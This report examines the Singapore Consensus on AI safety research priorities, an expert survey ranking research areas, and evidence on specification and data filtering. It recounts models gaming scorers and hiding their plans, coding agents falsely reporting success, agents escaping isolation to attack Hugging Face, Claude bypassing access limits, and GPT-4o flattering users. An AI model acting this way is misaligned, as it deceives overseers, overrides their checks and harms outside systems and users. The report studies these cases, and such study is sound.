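# The Singapore Consensus on developing trustworthy, reliable and secure AI systems

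## What the Consensus is, and what its experts' agreement shows

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a list of technical research problems that scientists, company researchers and officials from several countries agree are worth working on to make artificial intelligence safer. It has two editions. The first followed a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and was published on 8 May, the date given on the web page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI). The second followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 and is dated July 2026. Both editions deal with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. These include chatbots, models that handle images and sound, and AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with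 little or no human oversight. The editions do not cover research on AI policy.

Singapore's government hosted both meetings, and staff of its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) helped coordinate the writing. Eight scientists planned the first edition. They included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risk, backed by about 30 governments. All eight stayed for the second edition, when the planning committee grew to fourteen.

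Singapore has its own reasons for hosting. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, told the second meeting that the country cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI and intends to compete on trust instead. She also worried about small states coming to rely on systems they do not control and cannot fully inspect.

### Where development fits

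*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorted the research into three areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe harms are. Development covers technical work to make a system safe before release, and control covers monitoring it afterwards and intervening when it misbehaves. Together the areas provide defence in depth, in which one layer may catch what another misses. The control chapter also included research on societal resilience, which prepares hospitals, banks, software maintainers and others for failures and misuse. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made resilience a fourth area, on the grounds that incidents had kept growing despite prevention efforts.

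The borders depend on what one counts as the system. Take a filter that sits outside a language model and blocks questions about bioweapons. If the filter is part of the system, building it is development; if the system is the model alone, the filter is a form of control. (The 2025 edition uses this example too, though the area numbers in its caption don't fit its own definitions, apparently through a slip.)

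The development section follows an order from safety engineering, which a household smoke alarm can illustrate. The specification defines what the alarm must do: sound a horn of a stated loudness, within a stated time, once smoke reaches a stated density. Design and implementation produce a device with a sensor, a battery and a horn. Verification means checking the device against the specification, for instance by timing a sample of alarms in a smoky chamber. Validation means checking whether the specification and the finished alarm serve the people in the house. Suppose every alarm passes in the chamber, but the specification requires such sensitivity that burnt toast sets the alarm off, and the owner removes the battery within a month. The manufacturer has verified the alarm but failed to validate it. Song and colleagues pair validation with the question "did I build the right system?"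 and verification with "did I build the system right?"

Alignment is harder to define, and it has many rival definitions. A common one covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower one, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still cannot tell what coherent goals or values, if any, the leading systems have. This definition relies heavily on verification, since a system that behaved well only when it detected a test would look aligned on all the evidence a tester could gather.

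A robust system continues to behave as intended in a broad range of circumstances, including when it receives unfamiliar inputs or inputs designed to make it fail. A "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions its developer meant it to withhold, exposes a lack of robustness. Assurance is the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and it requires specification, validation, design and verification together. The 2025 Singapore Consensus offers all of these only as working definitions and expressly does not claim that they are better than others.

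### How the drafters reached agreement

The 2025 planning committee wrote a consultation draft with proposals from the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute. The draft went to everyone at the conference, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and the writers revised it over several rounds in response to written and in-person comments. Between the editions, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub advertised a workshop on what the Consensus had missed, in *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, and welcomed people who had never read it. The 2026 text updates the 2025 one and went through a similar round of comments, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries.

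The 2025 edition states that its contributors' views "do not necessarily reflect those of their affiliated organisations", so an OpenAI or Anthropic employee's name on the list does not commit either company to the document's contents.

Although both editions list priorities, neither mentions a vote, a ranking, a budget or a timetable in its account of its process. In the 2026 edition's note for policymakers, Bengio and colleagues do pick out the directions that "experts judge most urgent" in seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control, but they don't explain how the experts judged urgency. Most of the note's cross-references to the development section are to design work, above all on open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and alter. Specification comes up once, for chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their harmful beliefs, as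 does verification, for adversarial testing of several agents working together. The entry on loss of control does not refer to the development section and relies on assessment, control and monitoring instead.

A list made this way is decent evidence of at least minimal agreement. Employees of competing American and Chinese companies and staff of government safety institutes saw the text and allowed their names to be listed with it. Probably few of them think any large part of it is worthless or dangerous to pursue.

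The experts' agreement is weak evidence of anything stronger than that they found the entries acceptable. Participants had little reason to oppose an entry that imposed no burden on them and displaced no other entry. Some of the agreement also predated the Singapore conference, since the draft drew on agendas that several participants' employers had already published. The organisers also wanted agreement. On the conference website, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the document's aim as "to demonstrate substantial consensus". Since the process had that aim and no vote, outsiders cannot tell from it how many participants doubted a given entry, or how strongly.

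### A survey that did rank

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists for numerical ratings. It ran from December 2024 to March 2025, before the first Singapore meeting, and 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part. The eight organisers, three of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had divided technical safety and security research into 105 areas under 20 headings. Respondents chose the headings they knew about and rated the areas beneath them.

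Experts rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about an area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The organisers multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76.

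Forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. It was followed by tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (20.22), tests for deception and scheming (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of hacking ability (19.13). In the Consensus's terms, monitoring agents is control and the other four are risk assessment. Development work first appears below these five. The survey's headings do not match the Consensus's, so the first column below is a rough sorting.

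| Step | Area in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues | Rank of 76 | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Managing conflicts between different values | 10 | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
| Specify | Pluralistic value alignment | 19 | 4.00 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 16.00 |
| Specify | Robustness to underspecification | 26 | 4.17 (6) | 3.67 (6) | 15.28 |
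| Design | Auditing and filtering training data, and human feedback in pretraining | 38 | 4.00 (4) | 3.50 (4) | 14.00 |
| Design | Verifiable and robust architectures | 45 | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| Design | Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51 | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 |
| Design | Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 62 | 3.60 (5) | 2.80 (5) | 10.08 |
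| Design | Targeted changes to model behaviour, including unlearning | 67 | 3.00 (4) | 3.00 (5) | 9.00 |
| Verify | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Verify | Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
| Verify | Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

Respondents rated specification highest of the three steps. Within verification, they thought well of checking whether interpretability methods (ways of explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings) are reliable, but much less of mathematical proof. They rated design poorly, and unlearning (training meant to remove a dangerous area of knowledge from a model) was in a group ranked near the bottom.

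That last result seems to conflict with the 2026 Consensus, which lists unlearning that survives later retraining among the most urgent directions for open-weight models. The two can be reconciled. The survey's entry covers other techniques besides unlearning, and only four people rated its importance. The question also concerned what $10 million would buy in two years, which could be little even for an urgent problem.

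The spread of the ratings is more informative about the Consensus than the averages are. Twelve people rated verifiable and robust architectures, and they disagreed more than the raters of any other area. The variance was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, so both standard deviations were more than one and a half points on a five-point scale. Feature and circuit analysis, which traces a model's behaviour to small parts of its network, had the second-largest spread, and limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks had the fourth. The Consensus's development section includes all three. The survey respondents and the Singapore participants were mostly different people, but such wide disagreement among specialists is unlikely to have vanished by April. More likely, people who disagreed about whether a line of research would succeed could still agree to list it.

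The ranking deserves little trust. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had answered "neutral", it would have dropped to sixth. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. The organisers had mainly recruited people who had written papers used as examples of the areas, so many respondents may have been rating their own fields, and nobody can check because the answers were anonymous. Every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability was dropped because it had too few ratings. The wording about $10 million and two years also puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues themselves call the results directional.

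### Reception and money

Supporters value the Consensus largely because agreement was reached at all. In February 2025, some weeks before the first meeting, the United States and Britain had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Tegmark told the Euronews journalist Pascale Davies, in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that the summit had left a false impression of disagreement about AI safety. Xue Lan called the Consensus "a promising sign" at a time of geopolitical fragmentation. IMDA officials, writing on the OECD's AI policy site in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, value it as a shared roadmap and a common vocabulary, especially for Southeast Asian countries trying to coordinate their rules. All of these people helped produce the document or work for its host. Tegmark also describes a consensus between governments and companies,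 which is a broader claim than the 2025 notice about individual views supports.

Tegmark argues that rivals would cooperate because companies can share safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce", and because no government gains from another's disaster. The drafters make the same point with Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but share safety information. The argument is strong for measures such as filters that keep bomb-making or abuse material out of training data, but it seems weaker for much of the rest of development. Bengio and colleagues describe poor reliability as a leading obstacle to selling AI agents, so a company that found a way to make agents reliable would have a commercial reason to keep it to itself.

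Published criticism of the Consensus is much rarer than praise. But someone mainly worried about human extinction could object that, of the seven policy areas in the 2026 edition, only loss of control and biological and chemical weapons bear on it directly, and that most entries are too broad to help a funder choose which project to back first.

That matters because money is short. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives making the most of limited resources as a reason for countries to work together, and the 2026 drafters hope their text will inform funding. In her speech, Teo said Singapore was "encouraged by offers of funding" for research projects prioritised through the Consensus, and hoped such projects would turn dialogue into action. She named no funder, sum or project. As of early December 2026, no named project appeared to have been publicly linked to those offers,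 although a grant announced only on a funder's website could easily have been missed.

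## Specifying the desired behaviour: evidence from incidents and theory

Part 2.1 of both editions of the Singapore Consensus covers the first step of development, defining how a system should behave. It uses "specification" for both a written document, such as the rules a company publishes for its chatbot, and the training signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. A company can write a sensible document and still train on a score that rewards something else, and several of the incidents below fit that description.

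### What the two editions ask for

Both lists begin with reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was designed to capture. Unclear boundaries come next. A laboratory protocol may help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, and someone can split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. Judging each request separately will let all of those questions through, while a stricter rule will block the vaccine researcher.

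The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* has five more entries. It calls for methods for finding loopholes in a specification, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to cause failure) of the specification itself. It also calls for systems that cope with one person's changing and contradictory preferences, and for acceptable ways to balance the preferences of many people. An entry on stress-testing mentions reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that evaluates it. The last entry covers how specifications could respect law and ethics, and how autonomous systems could learn to follow the law.

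The 2026 edition has three entries instead of seven. Balancing preferences and legal alignment (making systems respect the relevant law) are now combined in one. The entries on loopholes, stress-testing and changing preferences are gone, apart from a sentence about preferences that are "malleable, constructed, or incomplete". The cut may be an editing mistake, since the outline at the start of the 2026 chapter still lists methods to discover loopholes. The loopholes entry would have been relevant to an incident in July 2026, the month on the cover, when about 700 AI agents attacked a company's systems, apparently to find out how an automated scorer worked.

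The drafters added a description of published model specifications, which some companies call constitutions, as an emerging best practice. They also cited newer work on legal alignment and warned against "pluralism washing", which means using technical methods for balancing opinions in ways that distract from bias and unequal power. They added a strong claim about flattery and mental illness as well.

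### Training on approval

On 24 April 2025, two days before the first Singapore meeting, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

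A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how training produced the change. After learning from example answers, a model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals rate them on criteria such as correctness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written Model Spec, and whether users like them. Training then makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had limited flattery.

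A small shift in weights can favour flattery, even if nobody has decided to reward it. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal is weighted at 80% and user approval at 20%, the candid answer scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

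The release checks then missed the problem. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Thumbs-up clicks are among the measures in such trials, so the company was partly checking the model with the same kind of data that had helped to skew it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery and launched the update because users had responded well. Its Model Spec already explicitly discouraged flattery, so the fault lay in the training score and the tests rather than the written rules.

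OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The general mechanism is convincing, but it is unknown how much this signal contributed to the problem.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus goes much further, stating that this type of behaviour "has led to psychosis, mental health crises in users, and even suicide". Case reports, which describe one patient or a handful, can't establish that. A psychiatrist with the chat logs can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion and that the patient then got worse, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would become psychotic or die by suicide during a period of heavy use even if chatbots had no effect. To estimate an effect, researchers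 would need a comparison, for instance between similar people who used more and less flattering models.

The worry is still reasonable. A log in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal plan is evidence of a serious failure, whatever the person would otherwise have done, and chatbots plausibly contributed to some of these cases. The Singapore Consensus uses more defensible wording in its chapter on risk assessment, where it says that language models "have been involved in" suicides and other incidents among vulnerable people.

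### Gaming the score

Reward hacking is easier to study in programming, where automated tests often score the work and a person can read the code afterwards. Both editions describe a case from Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in which a model searched for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, stated "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. According to the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*, when the developer trained the model to avoid such plans, the model learned to obscure them instead. The developer had in effect added a second measure, the absence of visible plans to cheat, and the model learned to game that too. The 2026 edition leaves out this more troubling half of the result.

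Models seem to know that users don't want such cheating. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, catalogued reward hacking in its own tests and concluded that the models knew it went against users' intentions. Cheating also happens in ordinary work. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the tests as converted. The sessions came from a public dataset and the traffic of Zhang's organisation, Transluce, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

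Reward hacking may also lead to other misbehaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments. The model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, though the researchers had not trained it to do any of these things.

The attack of July 2026 was reward hacking on a far larger scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. To pass a task, an agent must break into a target program through a given weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform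 for sharing AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the motive using the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. Their main reason for attacking Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around.

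METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks, so a clearer written task might have changed little. The investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. Written reasoning is also only indirect evidence of what drives a model. Still, METR estimates that efforts to fool the scorer made up most of the board's activity in the days before the attack, which leaves little doubt about the general aim.

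Anthropic's incidents in 2026 look more like cases of a missing constraint. In July the company disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It later judged that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given", and that some had tried to stop. In October it described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but it gives few details, partly to protect the organisations concerned, so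 outsiders can do little to check this.

A person who asks an assistant to fetch some figures rarely adds "and don't bypass the paywall". People leave many such constraints unstated because a human assistant would know them, and no list can include them all. This seems a better argument for research on specification than the Hugging Face attack, where the agents recognised the limits of their task and ignored them.

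### Which incidents were preventable

The 2026 drafters write that the established methods of prompting, fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model), red-teaming and monitoring could probably have prevented some recent incidents. In their executive summary, they write "many" instead of "some". They don't list the incidents they consider preventable, so the claim is hard to check.

The cases above give it some support. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o, it was already researching related behaviour, such as emotional reliance. It could have added a test for flattery to its release process, as it later promised to do, or acted on its testers' unease. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's July incidents, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, which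 somebody could have checked. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

Safeguards can prevent an incident without fixing the model, though. When Anthropic edited one of the July transcripts to make it clearer that the setting was real, its model Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. An isolated test environment would have protected the outside systems without removing that tendency. On this problem, the Singapore Consensus mainly recommends studying why organisations fail to apply the safeguards they have. That fits the GPT-4o case well, but no existing method has reliably removed models' tendency to satisfy a scorer by any means.

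### Asking the user

Both editions suggest a different approach to the training signal, called the assistance game. In this mathematical model, a person and an AI system share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but the system is uncertain what those preferences are and has to learn them from what the person says and does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of this problem. A system can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the user allow or block it. Suppose the system believes that an action would be worth +1 to the user with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. A well-informed user allows the action only if it would help.

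| Choice | If the action would help (0.6) | If it would harm (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the user | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Asking the user is the best option because the answer gives the system information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational user is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system is uncertain whether its action would help or harm. A system with this uncertainty therefore has an incentive not to disable its off switch.

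The benefit of asking depends on the user's judgement. If the user gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. At an error rate of about 43%, it is worth nothing. The benefit also depends on the system's confidence. If the system is 95% sure that the action would help, acting at once is worth 0.85, while asking a user who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.845, so the system does slightly better by ignoring the user. That might be right in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler alone on board, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation will lead a system that is confident and mistaken to override people.

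The model also assumes that the system already has the right aim. The ExploitGym agents were uncertain about the scorer and worked hard to reduce that uncertainty. An assistance game instead requires a system that tries to learn what people want, and the proof does not show how training could produce one.

### Preferences that move

Assistance games usually treat the user's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) challenges this assumption. In its model, the value of an action depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

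Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he rates that first exposure at −100, but he then becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, since three exposures total +100. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one.

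Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence looks desirable. A system therefore can't determine from the mathematics alone whether it is educating someone or manipulating them.

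This undermines the worked example above. A system could turn the −2 into a +1 by persuading the user to like the result, and that would count as a success in the table. GPT-4o's training on clicks had a similar weakness, because it rewarded whatever pleased people when they clicked.

The 2026 Consensus also cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) on preferences that are incomplete or that people construct as they go. Someone may have no preference between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter, and still have none if nursing paid an extra £100 a year. If they valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra money would decide it. A single scale of value can't represent this, because on such a scale any two options are either equal or one is better.

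These objections are strong against a provably optimal assistant but seem weaker against the practical advice to ask before doing something drastic. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that people generally help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

### When people disagree

Even if every user had clear and stable preferences, a company would still have to choose among them. Voting, which the Singapore Consensus mentions, is the obvious method, but it can fail with only three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are deciding how a chatbot should treat questions about dangerous drug doses.

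| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Answer | Answer with a warning | Refuse |
| Ben | Answer with a warning | Refuse | Answer |
| Chloe | Refuse | Answer | Answer with a warning |

Ana and Chloe prefer a plain answer to a warning. Ana and Ben prefer a warning to a refusal. Ben and Chloe prefer a refusal to a plain answer. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no consistent preference. If the group votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order decides the result. For example, starting with a plain answer against a warning ends in a refusal, while starting with a warning against a refusal ends in a plain answer.

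Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options based only on how people rank those two, and not letting one person's preferences always decide the result.

Social choice theory, the study of such methods, remains useful because it identifies the trade-offs each method involves and the conditions under which the problem disappears. Chloe's ranking causes the cycle here because she likes refusal best but prefers a plain answer to a warning. If she ranked the options by strictness, the warning would beat both alternatives. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), whom the 2026 drafters cite, argue that developers should use the theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. Developers who pool users' clicks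 are already combining preferences, and a simple pool gives more weight to people who click more.

The warning about pluralism washing applies even to a well-designed vote. A company could let users vote on a chatbot's tone while keeping every decision about its sale and purpose to itself. The warning is fair, but it fits poorly in a document that excludes policy research, because better voting rules won't redistribute the power to make those decisions.

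### Testing the written rules

Published specifications at least let outsiders look for contradictions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did so in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with giving sound business advice.

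The team kept more than 300,000 varied scenarios and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether disagreement between models pointed to faults in the rules. They had three judges, one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which was then the only detailed specification open to the public. The OpenAI judge, o3, was also one of the five, so it judged its own answers too. A majority of judges faulted all five answers in 0.7% of scenarios where the five models disagreed little, and in 9.7% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave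 no acceptable answer. When the team read such cases, they found principles that contradict each other.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. The scenarios were deliberately hard, and "faulted" includes answers that the judges found merely ambiguous. The judges agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If one judge's objection is enough to count as a fault, the figure rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The five models also come from one company, so they may share a fault unrelated to the document. But the judges' disagreement is informative, because Zhang and colleagues traced much of it to different readings of the same principles. Developers increasingly use language models to score answers against written rules during training, so an ambiguous rule can make the training signal inconsistent. The method is also close to what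 the 2025 drafters wanted in their entry on loopholes, so removing that entry a year later looks like a mistake.

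## Designing systems to the specification: evidence from training experiments

Developers turn a specification into a working system mainly through training, so Part 2.2 of the Singapore Consensus deals largely with what to train a model on and how to make the results last. The 2025 edition treated open-weight models as one kind of robustness problem. The 2026 edition gives them their own entry, adds entries on agents and interaction between agents, and moves safety by proof to the part on verification.

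### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. A developer can try to keep a model from learning about a subject by removing the relevant documents before pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants).

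In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien (not the O'Brien of the expert survey), Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well such ignorance lasts. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strict filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a trained classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

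O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a normally trained model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well. But the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the circuit-breaking models withstood. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

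The filter did not stop a model from using hazardous information given to it. The filtered models did well when a test question came with a passage containing the answer, and an agent with web search could find such a passage itself. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up in every test. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a version of filtering was also ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, perhaps because of how the developers implemented it.

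The test was a stand-in made of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to bioweapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Their models were also weak for the time, so the experiment can't rule out that a frontier model trained on far more text could piece together what the filter removed.

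Filtering at scale is also difficult because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a developer has 1 billion documents, 0.1% of them hazardous, and a filter that catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless documents | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 |

More than nine in ten of the discarded documents are harmless. They make up only 1% of the collection, but the filter's mistakes would probably be concentrated in ordinary biology and medicine, where the loss does the most damage. The filter also misses 50,000 hazardous documents, and nobody knows how many it takes to teach a model the subject. A second check on the flagged documents reduces the harmless losses but lets more hazardous documents through. If it restores 90% of the harmless documents and mistakenly restores 5% of the hazardous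 ones, the harmless losses fall to about 1 million, but the number of hazardous documents that get through rises to 97,500.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents because useful documents often contain unwanted passages. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the discarded documents in training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was about twentyfold, but only threefold in their smallest model, so it may grow with model size.

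Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens here, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. The two experiments used different subjects and model sizes, and they defined recovery differently. Getting better at predicting medical prose is probably much easier than learning to answer specialist questions. A claim that a method is "ten times" or "twenty times" more resistant therefore means little outside the experiment that produced it.

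### Shaping conduct

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. An experiment by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) fits that idea. They also trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and varied the text about AI in the training data. Some models' data contained almost nothing about AI. For others, they added articles, stories and lecture transcripts, written by language models, in which an AI behaved well or badly in a high-stakes situation. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

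The team then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the AI's own objectives. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action. The extra documents covered the scenarios in the middle column but not those in the last column.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios the documents dealt with | Other scenarios |
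|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing text about AI, and the benefit persisted after later training in conversation and safety. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest conduct, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its scores on seven tests of ability were 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average. After the later training, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also chose better than the ordinary model, which is hard to explain.

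The last column shows that the models did more than memorise answers. But every scenario was a brief question with two options, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that a model can learn which option people approve of without acting on it when it has tools and a task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured tendencies in simple settings. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so they could do only one for each condition.

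That expense is also why developers can't find the source of a behaviour by retraining the model repeatedly, leaving out a different document each time. The 2026 edition adds an entry on cheaper ways of tracing behaviour to training data. Influence functions, which Grosse and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, use the finished model to estimate how much more or less likely an answer would be if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. If a model resisted being switched off and the documents with the highest estimated influence were robot stories, the developer could test whether those stories contributed to the behaviour. The estimate is most accurate for small changes, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the developer removed every robot story at once.

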